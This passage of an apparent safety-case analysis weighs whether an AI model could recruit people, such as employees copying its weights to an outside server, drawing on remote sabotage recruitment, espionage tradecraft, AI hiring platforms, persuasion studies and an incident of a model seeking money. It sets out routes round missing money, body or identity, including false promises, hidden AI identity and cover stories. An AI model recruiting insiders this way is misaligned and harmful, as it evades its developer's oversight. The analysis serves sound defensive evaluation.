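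An officer who met agents in a European capital would risk exposure and expulsion, whereas a remote handler whose agent is caught loses someone who is easy to replace. A German security official told OCCRP that low-level agents are "cheap, fast and safe", meaning safe for the recruiter. An expert from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, made the same point to *The Guardian*: "You don’t have to be in even the same time zone as your agents" (RUSI, *‘Disposable’ operatives for hire are a new menace for western countries*, 2026).

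The payments are small by the standards of espionage. RUSI's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026) gives the range in its title, and one of the researchers behind the figures compares the rates to a menu. According to ICCT, most agents who travelled to their targets received a few hundred euros, while committed supporters of Russia often received several thousand for more ambitious attacks. A remote recruiter still needs a way to pay, but these recruits did not also require a personal relationship.

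The agents are clumsy and many end up in prison, but this makes little difference to a developer's claim. The claim puts an upper limit on the probability of a harmful act, and a warehouse fire is still a harmful act if the police arrest the arsonist a week later. Arrests affect that probability only if they come before the act or stop the recruiter from trying again.

### Why officers still want to meet

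The case for meeting in person is strongest for the *cultivated insider*, a person with valuable access whom a recruiter wins over through a long relationship. A government official with access to secrets has far more to offer a recruiter, and far more to lose, than the London arsonists, who needed a car and something to start a fire with. The evidence from Telegram may therefore not apply to such an official.

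Kyle Cunliffe, an intelligence scholar at the University of Salford, examined whether American and British officers could use the internet to recruit senior officials living in Russia and China. Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, concluded that a "tradecraft paradox" would usually prevent it. Tradecraft means the methods that officers use to recruit and handle spies. The paradox arises as follows:

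1. In a closely watched state, any contact with an official may alert the security services.
2. Before taking that risk, officers want evidence that the official has useful access, might agree, and is not a "dangle", someone the other side is offering as bait.
3. Officers can usually get that evidence only through the kind of contact they are trying to justify.

The CIA faced this problem with Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet citizen who tried to volunteer by approaching cars with American number plates at petrol stations in Moscow. Headquarters at first refused to let its officers meet him, because anyone taking such risks might already be under KGB observation or control. He became one of the few agents the CIA ran successfully in Moscow.

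Russia and China have made online contact risky too. A 2016 Russian law requires companies to keep the content of communications for six months and the metadata for three years. Chinese state media reported on "Li", a low-level agent whom a foreign operative recruited and ran for several years through the messaging service QQ. Li received a ten-year sentence, and the operative's old messages led investigators to about 40 other suspected spies. As Cunliffe acknowledges, the case also shows that a remote relationship can last for years under heavy surveillance.

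The paradox is weaker evidence for the value of meeting in person than it may first appear. It applies to meetings as well as messages, and in Moscow a meeting may well be more dangerous. It is also mainly about the officer not trusting the target, whereas a developer who argues that an AI can't recruit people because it has no body is claiming that the target would not trust the AI. Cunliffe also limits the argument to closely watched states and accepts that officers can make better use of the internet elsewhere. An ordinary company is much less closely watched than Moscow, although one that records and reads everything its AI writes might come closer.

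Dangles might also be less of a risk for an AI. "Privet Bot" was in effect talking to one, since journalists had invented Ivanov and given him a fake identity document. The recruiter apparently lost only a little time, whereas an intelligence officer who travels to meet a dangle can lose an entire operation.

Some evidence suggests that remote contact can work even with people from a closely watched state. In *From shadows to screens*, Schrijver and Wielders (2026) studied "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian military intelligence project that uses digital outreach to reach potential Russian defectors. But a defector wants to leave, so the recruiter doesn't have to persuade them to stay in their job and lead a double life.

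The better argument for meeting in person, which Cunliffe mentions only briefly, is that people form trusting bonds best face to face. Cunliffe also cites David Gioe, a former CIA officer, who argues that meetings give officers their best opportunity to assess their agents. Cherkashin, the KGB officer who handled Ames, also warned that pitches made without a prior relationship put great psychological pressure on the target and often failed.

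Several of Cunliffe's examples of online recruitment lead to a meeting in person. Roman Ushakov, a Russian interior ministry officer, volunteered through the CIA's website in 2009, and Yevgeny Chistov, a former police officer, is thought to have done the same around 2011. Both reportedly later met CIA officers abroad. A leaked report on GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, describes staff befriending targets online, sometimes so that MI6 could then contact them.

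These habits and judgements deserve some weight because they come from experienced people. But they don't show how much of the success came from being in the same room, because an officer who meets an agent also brings money, an organisation and months of attention. An experiment could isolate the effect of meeting in person by having the same people make the same request face to face to one group and by email or video to another. If people agreed half as often remotely, a developer would have reason to halve the probability of agreement in the calculation for similarly small favours, but would need another argument to extend the result to treason.

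### What SCSP would leave to people

Moore made a broader claim for human recruiters in a July 2023 speech, which SCSP quotes in its report on AI and espionage. He said that the bond that allows one person to confide in another would remain "uniquely stubbornly human". As the head of an agency that depends on human sources, he had reasons to think so. His claim is about whether the recruiter is human, not whether they are in the room, so it would exclude a robot sitting across the table but not a human officer on the telephone.

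SCSP endorses Moore's view but describes software doing much of the work. The system it imagines could manage hundreds of early relationships at once, making friendly small talk for months if necessary. It might also appear on video as a fictional officer who smiles and nods, since people are more likely to trust a face and a voice than text.

The report opens with a story set in 2028. A system called MARA identifies a researcher at a foreign ministry, code-named ALMOND, who has anonymously questioned the ethics of national research policy. With an officer's permission, MARA starts a conversation with ALMOND on a technical message board. Within about a week, ALMOND wants to keep talking and suggests a secure way to do it. The officer takes over only after that, arranging to meet ALMOND while posing as a visiting corporate recruiter.

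SCSP states that a language model wrote the story, so the story isn't evidence of what such a system could achieve. But it does show that SCSP would have the officer take over before anyone asks ALMOND to spy, after the software has found him, assessed him and started the relationship.

SCSP gives two kinds of reason for this handover, and only the first supports a claim that AI is unable to recruit people without a human. The first is that someone risking their life may have a powerful need for direct human contact, which SCSP thinks encrypted apps cannot satisfy. The second is that if a recruit is exposed and executed, somebody has to answer for the decision to recruit them, so SCSP wants an accountable person to make that decision. This is a sensible rule for an intelligence agency, but an AI trying to recruit people against its developer's wishes would have no reason to follow it. A developer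 who cites SCSP as evidence that AI needs a human to complete a recruitment should rely only on the first reason, which SCSP supports with expert opinion, not tests.

### Low-level agents, insiders and colleagues

An AI's lack of a body does little to support the claim that it could not recruit low-level agents. Russia's recruiters have shown that some people will commit serious crimes for a stranger on Telegram. A recruiter who skips the relationship will presumably be refused more often, but can tolerate that. In the invented example from earlier, a relationship forms in 20 per cent of cases and 10 per cent of those targets agree. If the recruiter skips the relationship, agreement can fall to 2 per cent and *p* will still be 0.1 per cent.

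These agents are limited by their access: a jobless 20-year-old can set fire to a warehouse but cannot copy a model from a company's servers. A developer whose claim covers only harms that require an insider can reasonably give the Telegram cases less weight. The cases still matter if an employee with the right access would do one small thing for a stranger, or if simple tasks lead to harder ones. In *Russia's “Disposable” Agents*, Mark Galeotti, an expert on Russian security, tells Shields that Moscow means to build up its recruits' skills gradually and use them in more ambitious operations.

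An AI's inability to meet people in person probably does matter for recruiting cultivated insiders, because officers who can choose usually try to meet them. It is much less clear that it matters enough to support the rewritten claim. Suppose that never meeting the recruiter makes targets ten times less likely to agree, so that *p* in the invented example falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. If the model approached all 400 employees, and each approach was independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would be about 4 per cent. The rewritten claim allowed only 0.1 per cent, so the developer would need other evidence that the chance is that low.

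An AI that already works with the target has less need to meet them in person. Martin and Mercer's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by RUSI, treats such a system as a possible insider because the organisation has given it legitimate access to things of value. The paper calls physicality a significant difference between AI and human insiders, "at least for now", but it is referring to sabotage and violence. Physical presence matters less for persuasion, since an AI office assistant talks to employees through the same chat windows they use with colleagues in other cities, some of whom they may never have met.

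Such an assistant could also avoid much of Cunliffe's paradox. An officer has to make a risky approach to find out whether an official is unhappy, careless or short of money. The assistant may learn these things from ordinary work, before saying anything suspicious. A developer that lowers its estimate of *p* because the model has no body should do so only for people the model would have to approach as a stranger.

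## Can an AI pay people, or hire someone to act for it?

Most of the people who burned warehouses for strangers on Telegram did it for money, and an AI may have none. If a target will act only for payment and the model cannot pay, the attempt fails however persuasive the model is. How much this supports a developer's claim that its model could not recruit people depends on how many targets would act only for payment, and on whether the model has no way to pay them.

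### Who has to be paid

The evidence that low-level agents want money is fairly consistent. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* draws on a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw for police, researchers and investigative journalists. It cites a former Polish intelligence officer's estimate that money is the main motive in about 95 per cent of recruitment cases in Poland. This is one person's estimate, but it fits ICCT's findings for Europe as a whole.

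Recruiters pay small sums. They have offered $400 for installing a camera. One workshop participant said that recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe receive. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, earned roughly $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland. Anyone with an ordinary company credit card could afford most of these jobs.

Moving the money can be harder than obtaining it. Pavan had to travel from Denmark to Poland to turn his Bitcoin into cash. According to the experts RUSI consulted, saboteurs' handlers like cryptocurrency mainly because it is easy to start using and many services don't check customers' identities. An AI couldn't pass an identity check in its own name, so the spread of services that don't require one removes an obstacle that would once have stopped it.

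Cultivated insiders vary more in what they want. In the earlier of Burkett's two figures, only 47 per cent of American spies named money as their motive. Those who do want money may want a lot of it, as Ames did. There seem to be no comparable figures for employees of AI companies. If the model deceives an employee into thinking a request is legitimate, it doesn't need to bribe them.

### RentAHuman

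The legal argument in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) starts from the practical point that an AI agent can already hire people through freelance websites such as Fiverr and Upwork if a user gives it card details or a login. It can then write to workers, fill in the forms and make the final payment. The people it hires may not know what their work is for.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, was built so that AI systems can hire people. Software can search its list of workers, post tasks and place payment in escrow, where the site holds it until the work is done. Two weeks after the launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers.

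*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 task listings publicly visible on 20 February. People had posted 204 of them through the ordinary website. The other 99, or 33 per cent, came through programmatic channels. Of these, 52 used a key that lets software post directly, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools.

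The two researchers separately judged whether each listing raised a security concern, and sorted those that did into six classes of abuse:

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating batches of email accounts |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Telephoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
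| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 people |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The study found a median price of $25 per worker across all the listings, excluding two joke offers of about $1 million. Most kinds of abuse cost less than $25.

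Some of the listings classed as abuse look harmless. Mehta and Deshkumar classed a timed delivery to a named person in Barcelona as security-relevant, and they present it as a complete route from software to the physical world. Krook reproduces the listing, in which an agent requested that someone bring its user a cold Pepsi. Other listings are more worrying, including one that called for a worker to find a particular person in San Francisco and make contact face to face.

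The researchers then wrote seven simple screening rules to look for things like account-creation keywords or requests to move the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram. Together the rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. That implies 51 abusive listings, but the six classes add up to 35, and the paper does not explain the difference. The rules would probably do less well on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling these ones. A developer could not rely on them in any case, because the marketplace would have to apply them.

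It is doubtful how much of this was AI hiring people. The researchers acknowledge that a human can post through a programmatic channel. They did find signs of automation: one account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another poster asked for results to be sent to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. But an ordinary script could do both without AI. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, so its labels don't help identify AI posters.

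Few of the tasks led to a visible hire, either. The listings had room for 12,049 workers, and less than 3 per cent of those places were filled, although the paper gives two different figures for the exact number. Willing workers were not scarce, since the median listing drew 29 applications.

A later audit found a similar market. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, 980 from RentAHuman and the other from one of two rival sites, and judged that 779 advertised real tasks. Requesters labelled as agents or bots posted 72 of these, under only 20 different names. Over half of the 779 had already been cancelled. YeckehZaare could not see whether anyone did the work or was paid.

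Abuse of this kind also predates AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abusive work such as creating accounts. RentAHuman shows that a model with money would find people ready to apply, but it doesn't show that models are hiring many of them.

If the claim is that an AI could not recruit insiders, hired strangers matter mainly as helpers. They have no access to a company's servers, but they can telephone an employee or turn up in person. YeckehZaare found that 48.5 per cent of the tasks required some action in the physical world. A model with money could therefore partly make up for having no body. In the invented example, *p* would rise from 0.02 back to 0.1 per cent if a hired go-between made relationships as likely as they are for a human recruiter.

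### Andon Market

A shop in San Francisco provides better evidence that an AI can hire people. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on the premises. It then gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and advertised for staff on Indeed.

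Luna interviewed about 20 people with its camera off, according to Blockchain News, and hired two of them full time. The calls typically lasted between five and 15 minutes. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told Good Morning America that Luna sometimes offered the job after about three minutes. But it also turned down computer science students because they had never worked in a shop. The founders said they watched the hiring and did not intervene.

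Luna told candidates that it was an AI if they asked, but did not always volunteer it. It said that disclosing this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". According to Moneywise, Felix Johnson, one of the two people Luna hired, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI scams, but he took the job.

Managing the staff went less well. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded with warnings and extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. HRKatha (2026) reported the dismissal in August. Petersson thought that a human manager would have acted much sooner.

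This depended heavily on humans, who signed the lease and still approve significant purchases. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so a candidate who accepted Luna's offer was really relying on a company. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

Luna also offered people lawful work in a shop, so its success is weak evidence that it could get anyone to betray an employer. It suggests that a model can find strangers, question them and get them to agree to work, once someone else provides the money and the legal standing. The same could happen in an ordinary office if a company lets its AI assistant order services. A contractor who received its order would have good reason to expect payment, because the company would pay the invoice.

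Luna spent money but has not earned any overall, because the shop has made sales but no profit. An earlier agent that Andon Labs and Anthropic put in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom lost money at first, but the loss-making weeks largely disappeared after they gave it a newer model and better tools. A developer whose argument depends on the model having no income should therefore check what the model could sell, as well as what people have given it.

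### A model that tried to find money

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes what one of its models did when it needed money and had none. During a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to open an account with an online service. It needed an email address to do so, and a phone number to get the email address. It could not find a free number, so it tried several ways to get money to buy one, all of which failed. It then found a free email provider that would accept it, and opened the account.

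Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which a mistake in the set-up had made untrue. The model noticed evidence that the internet was real but convinced itself otherwise. It was also running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic applies to its public models. Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing an aim of its own. However, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation, counts the episode as a clear case of "unauthorized resource acquisition".

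The two readings are compatible, and the disagreement about blame doesn't affect an inability claim. The model repeatedly failed to get money, which is some evidence that a capable model without funds may stay without them. But this failure ruled out only the methods that cost money, and a free one was enough. A developer who had listed "obtain a phone number" as a necessary stage and shown that the model could not pay for one would have reached the wrong conclusion.

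The model cannot always replace a target who wants $5,000 with a similar person who will help for free, as it might replace a paid email provider with a free one. But it needs only one person out of all those it can reach, and it can look for someone who wants something other than money.

### Promises to pay later

A recruiter can also offer money without having it. Participants in RUSI's workshop heard that saboteurs often never receive what their recruiters promised. In Lithuania, the 18-year-old convicted of setting fire to an IKEA store in 2024 received a used car, but not the promised €10,000. The promise affects *p* if the target believes it until they act, even if the recruiter never pays.

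The effect of disbelief can be put in a simple formula. Suppose that a target would do a job for a certain payment of *c*. The recruiter offers an advance *A* and promises a further sum *W*, and the target thinks there is a probability *q* of ever seeing the second sum. Leaving aside any dislike of gambling, the target accepts if

A + qW ≥ c

Someone who would do the job for $400 but sees only a one-in-four chance of being paid (*q*) must be promised $1,600 (*W*) if there is no advance. A recruiter who does not intend to pay can promise $1,600 as easily as $400. But larger promises are harder to believe, and if *q* falls as fast as *W* rises, no promise will be large enough. An advance avoids this problem and probably raises *q*, but the model needs real money to pay it.

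The law gives people little reason to trust an AI's promise to pay. As the legal commentator Kazempour points out, no legal system recognises an AI as a person, so a worker it fails to pay cannot sue the AI itself. This matters less for criminal work, because someone who commits arson for Russian military intelligence cannot sue for payment either. People who do such work have to rely on other signs that they will be paid, namely that the recruiter evidently has money, has paid others, or will want more work done.

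An AI that admits to being one is at a disadvantage on all of these. An employee offered $5,000 by the office AI assistant will wonder whether it has the money. The assistant may have no record of the promise next month, and its developer is unlikely to honour a bribe. If the target thinks the recruiter is human, these doubts don't arise, and the promise is about as believable as any other stranger's.

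Reports so far from people who have worked for AI agents are discouraging. In the RentAHuman study, one of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application, so no payment was due. In the same dataset, 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no worker as hired, which Mehta and Deshkumar take as a sign that requesters often get work done this way without paying. It could also mean that many requesters closed listings they no longer wanted.

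The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a *WIRED* reporter who offered his services on the site for two days and earned nothing. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and, when he hesitated, sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes a man who did a $270 job for an agent and said he was never paid. The agent announced that the money had been released, and the people running the agent said that they had sent it and that the site might be at fault. To a worker, a broken payment system looks the same as a dishonest employer, and both lower *q* for the next AI that makes an offer.

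A broken promise hurts a recruiter most when the recruiter needs the same person again, as Cherkashin needed Ames. But the rewritten claim is about an employee copying the model to an outside server, which has to happen only once. By the time the employee discovers that no money is coming, the model has already been copied.

### When the lack of money supports the claim

Money is a resource rather than a skill. A developer can count an AI's lack of money as a reason that a particular deployment is safe, but only if the setting guarantees that lack and if people would have no other sufficient motive to act for the AI.

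The guarantee has to cover more than access to a bank account. A model that can approve invoices, use card details saved in a browser, issue refunds or give away the company's computing credits can reward people, even if the deployment record lists no payment access. A reviewer could reasonably ask for a list of everything of value that the model can transfer.

Even with a perfect guarantee, the unpaid motives remain, and the invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose that *p* is 0.1 per cent for a model with money, and that taking the money away removes every success in which money was the main motive. If the proportion is 95 per cent, as the former officer estimated for Poland, *p* falls to 0.005 per cent. If it is 47 per cent, as in the American spy cases, *p* falls only to 0.053 per cent. The model then approaches all 400 employees, and each approach is independent of the others:

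| Share of successes that depend on money | *p* without money | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.005% | about 2% |
| 47% | 0.053% | about 19% |

The rewritten claim allowed 0.1 per cent, so the lack of money is not enough to support it on either assumption. The calculation is rough, because the motives of known saboteurs and spies may differ from those of a software company's staff. It may also understate how dangerous the model is, because it assumes that people who mainly wanted money would not have acted for another reason if nobody had offered any, and that nobody would act on a mere promise of payment.

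Unpaid motives can be strong. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man who told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Police later arrested him with a crossbow. Nobody had offered him money, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for what he did. Chail was mentally ill and had formed the intention himself, so the chatbot did not recruit him, and it would be wrong to generalise from his case to ordinary employees.

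An office assistant can also offer people its work, which no payment control would catch. It can finish an employee's report or fix the code that was about to lose them a promotion. Burkett's principle of reciprocation suggests that some people would feel they owed it something. Most would presumably not feel they owed it the company's secrets. Testers could find out, without paying any bribes, whether real users it had helped would grant it a small exception to the rules.

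## Does it matter that the recruiter's identity cannot be verified?

Whether someone does a favour for an AI may depend on who or what they think is asking. An AI has no passport, career or family for a target to check. But people often act for human recruiters whose identities they can't check either. Neither the London arsonists nor, allegedly, the elderly Russians who burned recruitment offices knew who they were really working for. Even the human officer in SCSP's story meets ALMOND under a false identity.

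A developer who cites the AI's lack of a verifiable identity as a reason it could not recruit people has to show that a human recruiter could prove something the AI could not, and that the target would care. Whether both are true depends on the target, who may take the AI for a human, know that it is an AI, or refuse to go any further without proof.

### What a human recruiter can prove

A spy needs to know which institution is behind the offer, but usually not the officer's real name. Ames walked into the Soviet embassy and Ushakov wrote to the CIA through its own website, so both could be fairly sure who they would be dealing with. An intelligence service may break its promises, but it has the means to pay an agent for years, take precautions to protect them, and perhaps get them out of the country if something goes wrong.

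People vouch for each other through institutions in ordinary life too. A footnote in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that AI company employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had to prove where they worked, with a company email address or other evidence. One of them is listed only as "Roon", a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Readers have good reason to believe he works there, even without his full name.

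A model that is recruiting people against its developer's wishes has no institution that will confirm its offer and no embassy where a frightened employee could take refuge. It can lie about either, and the lie will work on anyone who doesn't check.

### When the target takes the AI for a human

A study of romance-baiting provides the most direct evidence on whether people do check. In this fraud, a scammer builds an online romance or friendship over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficked into guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included managers, smugglers and money launderers.

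The insiders described three stages, which the researchers call Hook, Line and Sinker. Workers first contact large numbers of people and drop the unpromising ones, then build trust with the rest. Finally, senior specialists take over and extract the money. The first two stages resemble spotting, assessing and developing, and they occupied 87 per cent of the staff in one Myanmar operation of about 300 people. The workers followed scripts and played invented characters, so the victims were already trusting someone who did not exist.

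From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style or draft replies. Nobody described an AI running the whole trust-building stage by itself. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper.

The researchers then tested whether an AI could build trust. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two people over WhatsApp. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that imitated the way people text. Both followed a similar plan of friendly conversation, which the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks. The volunteers agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner for a week.

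At the end of the week the volunteers trusted the AI more than the human. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about seven times in 1,000 (*p*-value 0.007). The AI's lead was clear on emotional trust but not statistically significant on reliability. On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent (roughly ten people) and the human 18 per cent (roughly four).

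Several volunteers wondered about the AI. One asked whether "he" was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted that. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The volunteers may also have noticed signs earlier but liked their partner too much to look into them.

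Asking directly whether the agent was an AI didn't help. The researchers gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked them five questions, such as "Are you an AI?", each 20 times per model. The models never identified themselves as AI. These were 2025 models instructed to stay in character, so a developer would have to repeat the test on a current model.

The same team also tested three commercial content filters on 250 romance-baiting dialogues that a language model had written. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 per cent of the dialogues and the other two flagged about 2 per cent each, but the abstract reports a detection rate of zero because every flag was for something innocuous. One affectionate joke about awkwardness was flagged as harassment. Meta's filter caught nearly all of a comparison set of tax scams, which contain obvious threats, whereas the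 early messages in romance-baiting are simply friendly. This result weakens any control argument that relies on such filters.

The experiment has several limits. It was small, and about six people account for the difference in compliance. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's app. The human partners were beginners, and the researchers think real scammers would do better. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so the study didn't measure how many people would answer a stranger. All the conversations were platonic and in text.

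The request was also very mild, since installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings or a company's secrets. The insiders consistently described the last stage of the fraud as too important to automate, and the researchers expect people to keep doing it. That expectation partly reflects the scammers' circumstances, because they have skilled closers available and don't want to waste weeks of work. An AI recruiting for itself would have no closers to call on, and might accept a much higher failure rate.

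Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that targets would see through an AI's attempt to develop a relationship with them. Its participants had a week to do so, and some were suspicious. A developer could still argue that the final request would fail, because people who install an app for a friend would refuse to do something serious.

### When the target knows it is an AI

An AI that is open about what it is, or that works under its own name in an office, can't rely on being mistaken for a person. Whether it can recruit people then depends on how much less they are willing to trust it than they would a human recruiter.

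Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students in Germany answer a series of questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. Either a person or a Google model had written the partner's answers in advance. The students then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles.

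After conversations on personal subjects, students who believed their partner was human gave an average closeness rating of 4.17, compared with 3.72 among those who believed it was an AI. Students who thought they were talking to an AI also wrote answers about 8 per cent shorter, which the researchers take as a sign of lower motivation. Even so, their closeness rating rose by about one point during the conversation. When students thought all the partners were human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people after personal conversations, apparently because its invented characters revealed more about themselves.

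The exchange lasted 15 minutes, and the partner could never react to anything a student said because the answers were written beforehand. The researchers generated the AI's answers in February 2024 with PaLM 2, a model they call outdated. A current model holding a real conversation might do better under either label. That would be consistent with another closeness experiment, *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026), in which the perceived quality and human-likeness of the replies shaped people's reactions.

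People may be reluctant to deal with an AI before the conversation even starts. *The AI Empathy Paradox*, on the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's website, describes four studies in which people could choose an empathetic reply from a human or from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time. Yet in related research, people who said they preferred human replies rated the AI's replies as more empathetic once they had read them. Luna, the AI shop manager, did not mention in its job advertisement that it was an AI, to avoid much the same reluctance. An AI that openly writes to strangers as an AI will probably get fewer answers, but an assistant that people already use doesn't have this problem.

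Labels seem to matter even less for persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label they saw. Older findings are more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source.

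Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot secretly instructed to win them over. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying they were dealing with an AI, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

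| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

At least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label may have failed because it told them nothing new. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when someone who thought their friend was human learns that it is an AI. It does show that people were much more resistant when they knew what the chatbot was trying to do, though about half of the effect remained.

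This matters for recruitment because a recruiter can hide its purpose only until it makes the request. An employee whom an assistant asks to copy it to an outside server learns something about its intentions at that moment, unless it has a convincing cover story. Both effects can go into the invented example. Suppose that knowing the recruiter is an AI reduces the chance of a relationship from 20 to 18 per cent, roughly in line with the fall in closeness, and that revealing its purpose halves the chance of agreement, from 10 to 5 per cent. Then

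*p* = 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.18 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.045 per cent

If the model approached all 400 employees independently, it would have about a 16 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with the 0.1 per cent that the rewritten claim allows. Nobody knows how a rating of circles, or a shift in opinion on a policy, translates into a willingness to break the rules at work. The true reduction could be far greater, because changing one's mind in a survey has no consequences, but a developer would need other evidence to show that.

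### People who act for a system they know to be an AI

The campaign to keep GPT-4o is the largest documented case of people acting on behalf of an AI model. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to adjust and had preferred the old model's "conversational style and warmth".

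Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a small group can produce many of the posts. But the campaign continued, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts between August 2025 and March 2026.

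OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. Three days earlier, the #keep4o movement had accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users meanwhile tried to build their own versions of the model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

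Many GPT-4o users were attached to it without needing to verify who it was, even though they knew it was an OpenAI product. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

The campaigners were customers using lawful, public means to keep something they valued, and the studies of the campaign do not show that GPT-4o asked anyone to defend it, so the campaign should not be called recruitment. It is better evidence that an AI could have volunteers, like the employees Dassanayake and colleagues imagine, who come to believe that a company is wronging its model. But posting a complaint is much easier and less risky than stealing the model's weights, and we cannot tell from the campaign how many people would do the latter.

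A California lawsuit makes a much more serious allegation. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. The complaint alleges that Jonathan came to regard Google's chatbot Gemini as his wife and to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami airport (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). In September 2025 he allegedly went there with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck, which never came. He killed himself a few days later. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* adds that Gemini had allegedly convinced him he was the one chosen to free it from "digital captivity".

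Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. In May the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims concern what the chatbot said rather than how Google designed it (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026).

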